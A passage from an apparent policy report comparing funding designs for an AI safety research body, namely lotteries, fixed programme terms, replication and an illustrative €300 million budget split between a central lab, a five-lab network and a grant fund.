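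**Partial lotteries.** A partial lottery, like the British one for computing time, helps an unusual idea only if it survives the review before the draw. The Alignment Project, which did not use a lottery, shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. A draw among the 101 might have changed which ones got the money, but it would not have helped the roughly 700 already rejected. An earlier draw would have given more of them a chance and funded more bad projects. That may be acceptable for grants of £50,000, but few governments would choose a programme costing hundreds of millions by lot.

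**Fixed terms** of five to seven years for every programme release money for new ideas and make it harder for a large staff to keep a failing approach going. If ten six-year programmes all begin together, a new idea may have to wait six years for a place, but if their starts are evenly staggered, a place opens about every seven months. Fixed terms can still reduce variety if the same leaders choose each replacement or habitually renew favoured programmes. They can also cut off slow work just as it becomes useful. An outside panel with money to continue closed programmes would give such work another chance.

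A joint body could pay independent groups to repeat its most important experiments, ideally by other methods. The study of drugs and genes by Danchev and colleagues suggests that this helps. But outsiders can't repeat work on a secret model without access to it, and in both Bengio's network and the Centre's plan, the most sensitive results would be the hardest for them to check. Repeating a comparison of two large models could also take another half-year on the whole cluster, so the laboratory could check only some results. Someone other than its leaders should choose which, because the leaders might avoid checking the results they most wanted to be true.

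### One budget divided three ways

The designs lead to different spending. The illustrative figures below, which do not come from any of the proposals, divide €300 million over three years among a central laboratory with programme directors, a network of five independent laboratories with a pooled computer, and a grant fund with a computer for its grant-holders.

| | Central laboratory | Network of five laboratories | Grant fund with shared computer |
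|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and running costs | €210m, about 3,100 chips | €135m, about 2,000 chips | €120m, about 1,800 chips |
| In-house staff | €60m, 80 people | €150m, 200 people | €15m, 20 people |
| Outside grants | €30m, 60 grants | €15m, 30 grants | €165m, 330 grants |
| Who chooses the research questions | Programme directors, with the leaders' approval | Five laboratory directors | Applicants, with a panel's approval |

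The number of chips follows from the Centre's 2024 estimates, which imply that buying, housing and running one two-chip superchip for three years costs about €135,000. The table uses an assumed cost of €250,000 a year for each employee, half the Centre's figure, and €500,000 for each grant, close to the Alignment Project's average.

At this budget, the central laboratory's 1,300 extra chips do not achieve much. They would help with medium-sized training experiments, but both the laboratory and the grant fund have far too few chips to train a model like the leading companies' best. For the same €90 million, the fund could support another 180 projects.

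The network gives the most people secure jobs, and a director who disagrees with the other four can carry on. But each laboratory has only 40 staff. If each needs ten engineers and administrators, these support staff fill 50 of the network's 200 posts, whereas teams in a single laboratory could share them.

The grant fund lets the most people propose questions, but a single panel could still reject every proposal of one kind. Dividing the €165 million equally among three panels would give each enough for 110 grants and let a rejected applicant apply to the other two. The funders would have to pay for more reviewing, and applicants would spend more time on forms.

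At the Centre's scale, hardware is the main expense in any design that aims to train frontier models. The Centre's 2024 estimate of €31.5 billion includes €24.5 billion for chips, connections and buildings, and €4.5 billion for staff. It has no separate line for outside grants, which the Centre's programme directors would award under the 2025 blueprint. If they gave outside groups a sum equal to a third of the staff budget, the grants would total €1.5 billion, roughly 50 times the size of the Alignment Project. The Centre would then fund far more independent groups than any existing safety fund does, but those groups would depend on one institution for their money.
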